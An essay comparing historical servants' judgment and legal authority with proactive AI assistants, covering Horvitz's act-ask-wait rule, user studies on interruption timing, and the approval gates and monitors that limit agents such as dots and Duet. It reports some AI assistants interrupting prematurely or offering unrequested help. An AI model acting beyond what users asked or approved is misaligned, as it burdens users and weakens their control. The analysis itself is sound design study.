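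*Parodies, Hoaxes, Mock Treatises*, an edition of Swift's satirical works, includes an anecdote in which he corrects a servant for something closer to overreach. A poor woman came to the door with a petition. The footman read it and told her scornfully that his master had other things to mind. Swift heard this from the window and called them both up. He gave the woman bread and wine, then asked the footman when he had ever ordered him to open a paper addressed to his master. The footman had no authority to read the petition or to answer it. But any servant at the door had to protect his employer from unwanted callers, and this one may have thought he was doing so.

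### Correction and the "character"

Swift corrected his footman on the spot. Roberts, in *HSD Nine and Ten*, reprints gentler advice from a cookery book, *The Cook's Oracle*. Employers should praise servants into good conduct, not dismiss a good one for a slight offence, and wait at least a day before lecturing anyone. The delay gives the employer time to cool down. It also makes the lesson less precise, especially for a young footman who has served several meals since and may not remember which glass he misplaced.

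The harsher form of discipline was the "character", the account of a servant that a past employer gave to the next one, often in writing. Roberts told Joseph and David that their character was their "whole fortune through life", and that without one it was useless to look for a respectable place. He did not blame employers for making detailed inquiries about strangers, since everyone had heard of masters whose servants robbed them. English law did not oblige an employer to provide a character, so a mistress who thought her maid impertinent could dismiss her and also keep her from getting another job by refusing to write one.

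A footman's chances of staying employed also depended on what other people thought of him. Roberts advises servants to be civil to visitors, whose good word might be useful later. He warns them against bad company, which would damage their reputations, and against slandering one another, because a few careless remarks could put a fellow servant out of work.

This probably made servants more cautious than their employers wanted. A good guess about what a guest needed might earn a kind look, while a presumptuous one might be mentioned in the character. Servants who had left in disgrace had the most to fear, since the yearly moves that Taylor complained about show that plenty of servants left one house and found another. Roberts offered servants with an unjust employer little advice except to be patient, citing Jacob in the Bible, whose master changed his wages ten times in twenty years.

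### Butlers in training now

The International Butler Academy occupies a former monastery in the Netherlands and charges €12,750 for an eight-week course. For *Behind the scenes of butling*, West-Knights visited a class of 20 students in its sixth week. The students begin each day with an inspection of their lapels and fingernails, and they set the table with rulers. In one exercise, they carry trays of glasses while other people pelt them with oversized tennis balls, because guests at a crowded party don't look out for the waiter's tray.

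Students there are corrected constantly and in public. Each starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses them throughout the course. When West-Knights asked who was watching, an intern replied, "All of us." The school's head, Mr Wennekes, plays a sour and unpredictable employer so that students get used to such people. At breakfast he snapped at a student for pulling out the wrong chair for West-Knights. When West-Knights whispered to another student that he seemed scary, the woman smiled discreetly and said nothing. The school is also a recruitment agency, so the people who grade the students help decide where they work afterwards, much as a former employer once did.

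Bryan Boyle, a sociologist, trained and worked as a butler in Britain to study the job from inside. He also interviewed 26 butlers in private households and analysed 33 servants' manuals and memoirs from the last two centuries. Boyle and Vandebroeck (2025), in *The Labor of Distinction*, argue that butlers do four kinds of work to produce an elite way of life for their employers:

- curatorship, or managing the possessions and occasions that display the employer's class, such as a private dinner
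- menialism, or taking over tasks that the employer would find vulgar
- "Veblenian embodiment", or displaying the employer's status through the butler's own dress and bearing (the name refers to Thorstein Veblen, the economist who wrote about conspicuous consumption)
- non-personship, or keeping a social distance from the employer, usually by staying out of notice

The menial work includes thinking as well as cleaning. Boyle's *Labour of Distinction* describes "cognitive" dirty work, which lets employers appear at ease because somebody else has done the worrying. This also describes what Roberts wanted from Joseph when he told him to spare the lady the trouble of giving orders.

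The last item on the list recalls sociologist Erving Goffman's term "non-person", which he used in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* for someone who is present but whom others treat as absent. His standard example was a servant at table. Beeton's footman plays this part when he seems not to hear the jokes, though he must still pay enough attention to notice an empty glass. Being a non-person is somewhat at odds with the third kind of work, because a butler with a conspicuous uniform and exaggerated manners is there partly for people to look at. They are supposed to notice the butler's polish but don't have to consider his opinions.

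More than fifty years ago, the sociologist Lewis Coser argued that the servant was obsolete because modern people would not accept such a role without a religious justification. In *Twenty-First Century Butlers and the New Spirit of Service*, Boyle asks why butlers still accept it. Money and job security are part of the answer. Butlers who come from luxury hotels also tend to care about excellent service for its own sake. Boyle calls this an *illusio*, Pierre Bourdieu's term for a player's belief that the game is worth playing. Others enjoy living close to wealth and power, and share some of their employers' travel and luxuries.

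The students West-Knights met fit this fairly well. Maria, a chief stewardess on a superyacht, was "completely in love" with her profession and insisted that her care for the people she served was real. The school's general manager, Mr Deijkers, named transparency and sincerity as a butler's main qualities, and thought that acting a part all day would be "a terrible life". Both were speaking to a journalist at a school that sells butler training, which may have influenced what they said. Still, a butler can care sincerely about an employer's comfort while hiding a good deal, including irritation and fatigue.

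### What rules left to practice

Some of the manuals' rules are so exact that a beginner could follow them immediately. Roberts places each tumbler about three inches from the table's edge and explains how to measure the gap with a steel fork. Other instructions only name the skill. Roberts wants a quick, light and smooth step around the room, and says that "practice will soon bring you to this". He tells Joseph to watch for the host's signal to clear the first course but does not describe the signal, presumably because each host had a different one.

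The student who made the mistake over the chair at the butler school knew how to pull out a chair for a guest but not which chair was hers, and he couldn't have worked that out from a general rule. Likewise, nobody could deduce from Beeton's phrase "attentive to all" that a servant must fill a lady's cup but must not count her cribbage hand. Readers get some sense of the boundary from Beeton's story about John, but they would have learned it better by spending a week in the same drawing room.

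If servants learned mainly from complaints, they would have learned more about intrusion than about omissions. An employer would easily notice a footman who interrupted, but might never hear that a shy guest had wanted mustard with the duck and not asked for it. Employers did notice some omissions, such as an unanswered bell or cold shaving water, but these were mostly failures of routine, which the manuals already covered well.

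### Written rules for AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want Claude to rewrite the argument.

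Anthropic's guidance for Claude also covers unrequested help. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If Claude is unwilling to do a task as asked, it may suggest another route, but it should not do "something other than what was originally requested" unless the user explicitly asks.

Anthropic's rule lets Claude speak more freely than Beeton's footman could, but not act as freely as John did at the card table. The rule would allow the Scottish servant's remark about the lady in green, at least if he made it privately. Much of the silence that the manuals required protected the employer's standing in front of guests and inferiors. A user alone with an assistant needs that protection less, and usually has more need to know about the second bug.

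OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the first draft, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models to be as helpful as possible "without overstepping". A September 2025 revision added rules for agents that work by themselves for long periods. Such an agent should stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which includes what side effects are acceptable and when to pause for the user.

Like Roberts, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and like Beeton, it explains difficult boundaries with examples. Claude has also used the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible answers, so the same document is used both to teach the model and to grade it. But most of this correction happens before the assistant meets its user, whereas a footman was corrected by the family he was going to serve.

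Both companies wrote these versions before they released Duet and dots, and much of the guidance assumes that somebody has asked for something. West-Knights asked Hugo, the 18-year-old student assigned to her, where to buy Dutch peanut butter. He gave her directions to a shop, then left and came back within five minutes with a huge jar on a silver platter. She was embarrassed and delighted. A dot that notices overnight that an internet bill has gone up has no such question to interpret, only the bill and whatever the user said during setup.

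## Choosing whether to act, ask or wait

Someone who guesses that another person wants help can give it, ask first, or wait. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much trouble a wrong one would cause. Good servants looked for better evidence of what people wanted, and offered help in ways that caused almost no trouble if they guessed wrong.

### Making a wrong guess cheap

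The concierges at Sherman's Luxury Garden stood ready with umbrellas, and guests could take one or walk past if they had a taxi at the door. If a concierge had opened an umbrella over a guest's head and escorted her down the street, he would also have been guessing that she wanted one, but a wrong guess would have been much more annoying.

Beeton's footman, who offered sauces without remark, was in effect asking guests whether they wanted any. A guest could answer by helping herself or by carrying on with her conversation. The restaurant server who stood at the table to see whether the diners acknowledged him was checking whether they would welcome an interruption before he made one. If they kept talking, they had told him no, almost without noticing.

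*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes "overhearing agents" that work in a similar way. They follow what people are doing and quietly prepare something useful, such as materials for a lesson that two teachers are discussing. OpenAI's dots also prepare by doing read-only research between conversations, although they have to read the user's mail to do it.

### Horvitz's rule

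In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, turned this kind of judgment into a calculation. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start a task. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment.

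Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the sensibility of "an intuitive, courteous butler". In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and waited for an answer. It waited longer if it heard the user say "hmmm", and if no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Ten years later, Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2009) borrowed the phrase for the title of *Like an intuitive and courteous butler*, which described a task-management assistant with a separate software layer for finding helpful actions and deciding when they were appropriate.

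The rule itself needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Let B be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, if the user does want it. Let C be the cost of acting, again compared with doing nothing, if the user does not. (Horvitz gives a separate value to each of the four outcomes, and B and C are the differences between them.) The expected gain from acting is then:

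pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero, so when pB > (1 − p)C. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Two illustrative cases show how much the threshold can move. The numbers are invented, and the units could be anything the user cares about.

Suppose B is 5 for the umbrella at the hotel desk, because getting soaked is unpleasant, and C is 0.5, because a guest who doesn't want the umbrella only has to ignore it. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.09, so the concierge should have the umbrella ready even if only one guest in ten will want it.

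Suppose an assistant is considering a purchase that it can't reverse. If the user wants the item, buying it is again worth 5. If not, the user has lost the money, and C is 50. The threshold is 50 ÷ 55, or about 0.91. The housekeeper in the cookie example reached a belief of about 0.73 after one plate, which is above the threshold for the umbrella but far below the one for the purchase.

The rule also assumes that the assistant's estimate of p is right. Suppose the assistant buys whenever it is 95% sure the user wants the purchase, but users turn out to want only 80% of these purchases. It then loses an average of 6 units on each one (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50), even though its estimates satisfied the rule.

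### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant can also ask the user, who answers correctly. If the answer is yes, the assistant acts and the user gains B. If it is no, the assistant does nothing. Asking subtracts 1 from the user's gain either way, so the expected gain from asking is pB − 1.

For the purchase, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.98. Asking is better than waiting when 5p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.2. Asking is better than buying straight away when the expected loss from an unwanted purchase, (1 − p) × 50, is more than the loss of 1 from asking, which means p is below 0.98.

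| Probability that the user wants the item | Buy without asking | Ask first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −44.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −22.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.45 | 3.95 | 0 |

In the umbrella case, asking is never better than acting. Asking carries a penalty of 1, and the most it can do is avoid the penalty of 0.5 for an unwanted umbrella. A concierge who stopped every guest to ask would be more of a nuisance than one who stood there with an umbrella.

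This changes if asking is a small enough burden. If the concierge could ask by raising an eyebrow, a burden of 0.1, asking would be the best choice for any p between 0.02 and 0.8. In general, asking is the best choice at some value of p only if its burden is less than BC ÷ (B + C), which is about 0.45 for the umbrella and 4.5 for the purchase. Much of a footman's skill at table was in asking unobtrusively enough to keep the burden below 0.45.

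An assistant can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess. If the shop accepts free returns, C might fall from 50 to 5, and the threshold for buying without asking would drop from 0.91 to 0.5. LookOut similarly put its guess into a draft that the user could edit. When it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a guess was uncertain.

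Providers can also build in an approval step, where the assistant must always stop and get the user's consent. The dot in OpenAI's television example does this before it requests the refund. But the calculation was based on users answering correctly, and someone who has approved nineteen requests this week may not read the twentieth. If users approve one in ten of the purchases they don't want, then at even odds asking goes from an expected gain of 1.5 to an expected loss of 1, which is worse than doing nothing.

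The assistant may still lack the authority to buy anything, because the law or the user's instructions may rule out even a welcome purchase.

### Waiting for a better moment

The same help can be welcome now and irritating ten minutes later, and Horvitz's rule allows for this because B and C can change. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating hard on something else, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, since failing to help matters more. A bigger screen also lowers it, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the user is looking at.

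The table above always values waiting at zero, but in practice it can be worth more, because a helper who waits can still help later. Horvitz's team timed how long people spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. People took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) applies the idea to shops. Its assistant chooses among five interventions, including holding back, and forecasts what would follow from holding back as well as from speaking.

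Current AI models are poor at this kind of waiting. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, in which they planned a trip or event, or discussed research. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. Members of each group marked the best point for each message, and the earliest and latest points they would have accepted. The researchers gave 15 models the finished messages and asked them only to decide when to send them.

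When the models could read the whole conversation first, they chose someone's ideal point to speak up 57.8% of the time. This fell to 19.0% when they had to decide turn by turn, as a real assistant would. They sent 46.4% of the messages before anyone in the group would have accepted them, and 1.0% too late for everyone. On average, they spoke up about a quarter of the way through a conversation, while the participants preferred about halfway.

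Choosing when to speak is hard for anyone. Outsiders who tried it turn by turn hit an ideal point 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time, while the best model setup hit an ideal point 32.8% of the time. The models' written reasoning is more worrying. Like a footman who offers cream as soon as he sees the coffee pot, they justified speaking in 92.8% of cases by arguing that the message was relevant. They explicitly considered waiting for a later moment in 0.14% of cases.

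We can't learn much from the experiment about whether to speak at all. Somebody in the group had thought each message worth writing, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were against showing a message. The participants were also judging in hindsight, and a real interruption might have changed the conversation.

### The same trade-off in newer systems

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey of research on always-on assistants, organises the field around the rule that an assistant should intervene only when the expected benefit of acting is greater than the expected burden of interrupting. According to the survey, two groups of researchers have worked on this almost without citing each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers modelled the burden of interruption carefully but had no software capable of giving much help. Since 2024, others have built capable assistants and rediscovered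 parts of that burden, such as false alarms, mental effort and social awkwardness.

Xie and colleagues, who built the PASK assistant, put the trade-off into a single objective. The assistant should maximise the expected value of:

Σ γᵗ (R − λK)

At each moment t, R is the value of the help, and K is the cost of help that is unnecessary, badly timed or aimed at the wrong need. (Xie and colleagues use longer symbols for both.) The number λ sets how heavily interruptions count against help, and γ makes the distant future count for less than the present. For a single decision in which only unwanted help has a cost, this gives Horvitz's rule again, with λC in place of C:

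p > λC ÷ (B + λC)

The umbrella's threshold is still 0.09 if λ is 1, but it rises to 0.5 if λ is 10. So two assistants with the same knowledge of a user could behave very differently if their designers chose different values of λ. Adding up over time is also an improvement, because an unwelcome message can make the next one less welcome. But PASK has no separate option for asking the user.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues) splits p into two estimates: the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user will accept it. These can differ a good deal, since people sometimes refuse help they need because it makes them feel incompetent. PRISM makes both estimates before it starts any slower, more computationally demanding reasoning, so it can decide to stay silent with little computation when not much is happening.

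### Why researchers have no agreed measure of good timing

To improve timing, researchers need a way to score it, but they have no standard one. Scoring is difficult partly because people disagree. In the group chats that Wang and colleagues studied, participants agreed unanimously on the ideal point for only 30% of messages, though for 77% there was at least one point that everyone would have accepted. Some of the disagreement was reasonable. For example, a suggestion about snacks could fit when somebody first mentioned food or when the group came back to the subject much later.

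*FLUID* (2026) criticises tests that score all answers within a fixed period around the "right" moment as equally good. It proposes a period that starts at the first sign of need, or when the user finishes speaking, and ends when the help would no longer be useful. Within that period, an answer's credit depends on when it comes.

A score also has to penalise silence, or an assistant could get full marks by never speaking. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports that one system, Dispider, made fewer unwanted remarks than its rivals in one test but scored only 1.09% on F1. F1 combines the share of a system's interventions that were right with the share of needed interventions it made.

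Health apps have an easier time because they can often check what happened next. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses a trial in which an app randomly sent or withheld prompts to brush one's teeth, and the researchers had a record of when people brushed. Even so, the prompts were poorly timed because the app scheduled them around times that users had given, and people often brushed at quite different times. Of 3,319 periods with a prompt, only 1,808 included any brushing, and when the brushing came after the prompt, the average gap was 2.2 hours. A standing instruction can be wrong from the start if people misjudge their own habits.

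An's survey identifies the lack of a measurable outcome as the main obstacle for general assistants. A health researcher can randomise prompts and measure toothbrushing, but an assistant that mentions a higher internet bill has no comparable result to check. A user who ignores the message may be busy, happy to pay, or already on the phone to the company. An proposes a shared test with an explicit penalty for interruptions, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

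### Three trials with people

The most favourable trial was in Xie and Qi's *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), which studied people who were bored with their social media feeds but couldn't say what they wanted instead. Xie and Qi gave 28 people, aged 19 to 34, feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories. For half the participants, an AI assistant opened with an observation, such as that the feed was 75% food and fashion, and offered a few options to click. For the other half, the same AI model showed "How can I help you?" and waited.

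In 15 minutes, people in the first group looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post, compared with 4.1 in the second. The first group rated the acceptability of the AI's level of initiative at 5.61 out of 7, while the second group, whose AI was more passive, rated it at 4.18. Half of the second group did not open the chat in the first five minutes, and some said later that they hadn't known what to say.

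The assistant that spoke first also came with observations and clickable options, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from speaking first. After the user had scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appeared, and the AI gave its observation only if the user tapped it. This is more like the concierge with an umbrella than an interruption. In an earlier study with 12 people, nine preferred an AI that spoke up after several minutes of browsing. One participant said that an AI commenting after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

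Xie and Qi found no significant difference in how much control people felt they had, with average ratings of 5.14 out of 7 when the AI opened the conversation and 4.89 when it waited. They call this an important result, but 14 people per group is too few to establish that people felt equally in control either way. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about half a point less control to a full point more when the AI opened the conversation.

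*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that went much worse. It tested PEARL, an AI assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten people with computing degrees played one level with PEARL and another with an older tool that showed how other players had tackled the level. By default, PEARL gave advice every time the player added a new link to the board, with no pause between messages. Players could turn this off.

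Four of the ten players disliked the interruptions, and at least five minimised or abandoned PEARL. Average frustration was 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with the older tool. One player complained that it was "telling me the answer before I asked it". Another liked PEARL overall but got feedback before finishing a change. Several players who resented the interruptions valued PEARL's explanations when they asked for them, though some players found the advice generic. Li and colleagues wonder whether they had rebuilt Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unrequested help in Microsoft Office.

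PEARL treated every new link as a chance to help, which ignored both p and C in the rule. A player halfway through a plan probably doesn't want advice (p), and puzzle players may not want the answer spoiled (C). But the two tools differed in many other ways, so the frustration scores can't be attributed to the interruptions alone.

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave people more control over when AI offered help. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company used a text editor with AI "partners" that they could set up themselves. A user could, for example, create one to suggest evidence when a claim lacked support. Whenever the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, the system decided whether to offer help. An offer appeared as a small tag at the side of the page, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored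 it.

The partners made 1,100 offers, and people ignored 58% of them. They ignored 64% of the offers made after a pause, probably because a writer who has stopped typing may be stuck or may be happily thinking. They ignored only 35% of the offers made when they had selected some text. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with the example of a living room, which looks the same to an observer whether it is the person's own or a friend's, but calls for different behaviour. They have not yet tested their conceptual model.

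Writers opened only about 42% of the tags, yet they rated the timing 7.85 out of 10 on average. Horvitz's rule helps explain this. If opening a tag meant that they wanted the help, the offers were worth making on average as long as an unwanted tag did less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a wanted one did good. A small tag that disappears by itself surely does much less harm than that. One writer also remembered a good moment for a partner to appear when none did, a kind of failure not included in a count of ignored offers.

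Users differ in how much initiative they want. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested an AI helper for people filling in questionnaires. Its unprompted help was valued by 22 participants, while three wanted more autonomy, with help that was always available or that came on triggers they could set.

### What a week of testing can miss

Participants used the assistant for 15 minutes in the feed trial, 20 minutes in the game trial and a week in the writing trial. People may enjoy an assistant at first because it is new, or dislike it at first and get used to it. In the writing trial, satisfaction rose from session to session, but a week is too short to tell whether it would have kept rising, or whether the writers would have begun to depend on their partners to spot problems. That trial also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the assistant improved anyone's writing. The participants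 across the trials were students, computing graduates and software employees who already use AI, so we can't infer much from their reactions about how a retired person would respond to being prompted.

The assistants in all three trials also suggested only posts, puzzle moves and sentences, so their mistakes could do little harm. None could spend a participant's money or write to their friends. Gathering evidence about more serious mistakes would take much more testing. In the purchase example, an assistant should buy without asking only when it has less than a 2% chance of being wrong. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%, it would have to make about 150 such purchases in a row without a mistake.

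## How much a servant could do without permission

Employers gave each servant a limited area of responsibility, locked up what they most feared losing, and checked the accounts afterwards. They did this instead of watching a new housekeeper make 150 faultless purchases before trusting her to buy from the butcher. These methods took less effort, but when they failed, a court sometimes had to decide whether the employer or an outsider should bear the loss.

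### Keys, menus and account books

Beeton ranks the housekeeper second in command in houses that had no steward to keep the accounts and hire staff, and calls her the mistress's "immediate representative". The housekeeper usually chose the maids. In a house too small for a housekeeper, the mistress hired the servants, and the cook dealt with the tradesmen who came to the back door.

Some servants had hardly any authority. The Independent's *Servants, By Lucy Lethbridge*, a review of the history that Price also reviewed, mentions a "gong man" at Belvoir Castle whose only duty was to announce meals by banging a brass disc. He presumably had little room to overreach. A footman at the front door had a harder job. "Not at home" was a standing instruction that let him turn away everyone, but Swift's footman discovered that his authority to deal with callers did not include reading their petitions.

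A household that locked up its supplies did not have to rely on servants' memory or judgment to limit what they could do. Many eighteenth-century families kept their tea in a locked caddy, and the mistress held the key. Unless she gave a maid the key, the maid had to ask every time she thought someone would like tea. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, describes a much harsher version in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). Her mistress weighed out provisions three times a day and knew how many biscuits a quart of flour would make. The cook had to make good meals from what she was given and could not take a biscuit for herself.

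Many households also had something close to an approval step. The cook wrote the day's proposed dishes in a book or on a slate, and each morning the mistress crossed out what she didn't want. The cook then made the rest. This put all the day's questions into one short conversation, at a time the mistress expected and before anyone had bought the ingredients.

Mistresses checked most other spending afterward. Beeton wanted every payment, however small, entered in a daily diary and sorted at the end of the month under headings such as butcher and baker. If the family had a housekeeper, Beeton said the mistress should examine her accounts regularly so that the housekeeper could explain any increase. A housekeeper could expect fewer questions if her books always balanced. After a large increase, such as a doubled candle bill, she might have to ask permission before buying more.

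Even a partial inspection works fairly well against repeated small abuses. Suppose a housekeeper pads some of the entries, and her mistress checks one entry in ten at random against the tradesman's bill. If there are seven false entries, the mistress has a 52% chance of finding at least one. If there are twenty, she has an 88% chance. (This assumes that the tradesman is honest and isn't paying the housekeeper.) But inspection does little about a single large mistake, because it may come too late. If the housekeeper orders forty bottles of champagne, a mistress who reads the book on Saturday will notice the entry, but the guests may already have drunk the champagne.

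### The duchess's sheep

About a hundred years ago, a duchess asked her butler, George, if he didn't think a few sheep with lambs would make the fields "look furnished." He had supplied the sheep by the next morning. The Independent retells the story from Lethbridge's book as an example of servants satisfying the whims of the aristocracy.

George could have taken the duchess's question as an order, a wish or a passing remark. People often phrase orders as questions, as when a dinner guest asks whether you can reach the salt. The duchess addressed George by name and described what she wanted in some detail, and his job was to make her house look right. She is unlikely to have been asking his opinion, since duchesses did not often consult butlers about landscape. Most likely she wanted sheep and expected George to arrange it, in which case he was obeying a polite order and hardly anticipating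 anything.

Or perhaps she was only chatting, since people enjoy imagining changes to a view. If so, George anticipated a wish that she had not quite formed, and his speed was a problem because it left her no time to reconsider or to think about practical matters, such as who would keep the lambs off the lawn.

It is harder to judge whether George had the authority to act than whether he heard the duchess correctly. A butler was in charge of silver and wine, but sheep belonged to the farm. On an estate with its own flock, George might have sent word to the bailiff, who managed the farm and could object if he was saving that field for hay. The duchess could have had the sheep removed by lunch, which would make them rather like the concierge's umbrella, though more work to remove. If George had bought a flock at market on the duchess's account, he would have spent her money based on one remark,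 and a wrong guess would have been expensive.

George could have asked her, "Shall I speak to the farm, Your Grace?", since she was standing there. Asking was worthwhile even if he was nearly certain of the answer, because it was much less trouble than moving a flock. Perhaps he knew that she hated such questions. Some employers did, because part of the pleasure of having servants was that things happened without their having to arrange them.

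The duchess's phrasing also protected her, because she could claim the idea if the sheep looked charming and say she had only asked George's opinion if they ate the roses. An employer who hints makes the servant responsible for interpreting the hint, and George had much more to lose from misreading it than the duchess did.

I would call it good service if the sheep came from the home farm, and a lucky guess if he bought them.

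### When the employer had to pay

If George had bought the sheep on credit and the duchess had refused to pay, the farmer and any judge would have wanted to know whether George had authority to buy them. English courts heard many disputes of this kind, usually about more ordinary goods, because households bought so much on credit.

William Blackstone set out the basic rule in the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). If a master always paid a tradesman in cash, he did not have to pay for what his servant took on credit, because he had never given the tradesman reason to trust the servant. If he sent the servant to buy on credit even some of the time, he had to pay for everything the servant took, because the tradesman could not tell which orders came from the master and which the servant had invented.

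An employer could give a servant authority without saying so. If a cook ordered meat on account a few times and her master paid the bills without complaint, the butcher could reasonably conclude that she was allowed to order it. If the master then privately told her to stop and she ordered a ham anyway, he still had to pay for it unless he had also told the butcher. Lawyers now call this apparent authority, because it depends on how things look to the outsider.

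In Sir Robert Wayland's case, from the early eighteenth century, a master gave his servant money every Saturday to pay for what the servant had bought on credit that week, but the servant kept it. Chief Justice Holt decided that the master still had to pay the tradesmen. The master had chosen the servant, and Holt thought it more reasonable for him to suffer from the servant's cheating than for strangers to do so. If the master had instead given the servant money before each purchase, a tradesman who gave credit would have done so at his own risk.

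A private arrangement between master and servant did not protect the master against outsiders who had no reason to suspect it. In Rimell v Sampayo (1824), a master paid his coachman a large salary on the understanding that the coachman would supply the horses. The coachman hired some while wearing his master's livery, and the master used them. The master was liable for the hire unless the owner of the horses knew that the coachman was hiring them for himself. The owner could tell from the livery whose servant he was dealing with, but nothing indicated that the coachman's salary covered the horses.

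An employer was better protected if he had not dealt with the tradesman before. In Hiscox v Greenwood (1802), a servant damaged his master's chaise and took it to a coachmaker whom the master had not employed before. The coachmaker repaired it and refused to return it without payment. Lord Ellenborough ruled that the coachmaker had no right to keep it, because he had relied entirely on the servant when he could have sent a note to the master before starting work.

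Authority based on habit could continue after the job ended. In Summers v Solomon (1857), a jeweller had regularly paid for stock that his shop manager ordered from a London supplier. The manager left, took more jewellery from the supplier in his old employer's name and disappeared. The jeweller had to pay because nobody had told the supplier that the manager no longer worked for him. The case concerned a shop, but a family that dismissed its cook had the same reason to tell the butcher promptly.

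Blackstone also recognised authority that came with a servant's job. If a customer pays money to a banker's servant, the banker is responsible for it, because such servants normally receive money. Anyone who pays a clergyman's servant must pay again if the servant keeps the money. A steward who leases out a farm without asking the owner binds the owner to the lease, because letting farms is part of a steward's job. On that reasoning, a farmer would have had a stronger claim for sheep bought by a steward than for those bought by George.

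### "A frolic of his own"

The rule was different when a servant injured someone, because a victim such as a pedestrian who was run over had not relied on the servant's apparent authority. The courts instead asked what the servant had been doing at the time.

In Joel v Morison (1834), Joel sued Morison after Morison's cart knocked him down in Bishopsgate Street, in the City of London. Morison replied that the cart normally travelled between Burton Crescent Mews and Finchley, several miles to the north-west, and did not go into the City. He argued that whoever was driving it there was not doing so for him.

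The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that Morison's liability depended on what his servants had been doing. If they had been on their master's business and gone out of their way to call on a friend, he was liable, even though the detour was against his implied commands. He was not liable if they had lent the cart to somebody else without his knowledge, or if the driver had taken it secretly and was on "a frolic of his own", with no connection to his master's business. The jury found for Joel and awarded him £30.

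The difference between a detour and a frolic can be a matter of degree. In Storey v Ashton (1869), a wine merchant sent a driver and a clerk to deliver wine and bring back the empty bottles. When they were nearly home, the clerk persuaded the driver to set off in another direction on the clerk's own errand, and they ran someone over. The court held that this was a new journey, so the merchant was not liable. If the driver had only taken a longer road home, the merchant would probably have been liable.

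An employer could be liable even for an act it had forbidden. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival omnibus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. The company was still liable because the driver was trying to win passengers for it, which was more or less what it employed him to do.

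This makes a zealous servant a greater legal risk to an employer than a truant. A coachman who borrows the carriage to see his sweetheart is on what the law calls a frolic, so anyone he injures must sue him and not his master. But the master is liable if the coachman drives too fast because he thinks his master will be late. If George's sheep had escaped onto the road during the night and upset a cart, the duchess could hardly have argued that George was on a frolic.

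An AI assistant is not legally a servant, so these cases do not directly settle who pays when it makes a mistake. But some existing law takes a similar approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed what it did. A user who wants to review an order therefore needs to do so before the assistant places it.

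### What dots and Duet may do

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers at the launch of dots that they could delegate work as they would to a "high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The product's actual rules are much stricter than that suggests. A dot is supposed to stop before it books a table, whereas a Victorian housekeeper could order a week's meat without showing anyone the order.

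Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that before one of these agents, called dots, takes an action that could affect a user's accounts or share information, the action must pass an automated check called auto-review. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains, based on OpenAI's help pages, that a dot should also ask before it makes a payment or booking. For the most sensitive actions, the user must take over and complete them.

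Anthropic's rules for Duet are similar, though some of the limits differ. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists actions that need approval, including some that need it every time, and a few that Duet may never take. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background.

| | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Without asking | Read connected apps and do research between conversations | Monitor connected apps and prepare briefs and drafts |
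| With the user's approval | Make payments and bookings, and sign in with saved passwords | Make payments, open accounts, delete information and send potentially sensitive messages |
| Not even with approval | Change passwords or transfer money | Trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account |

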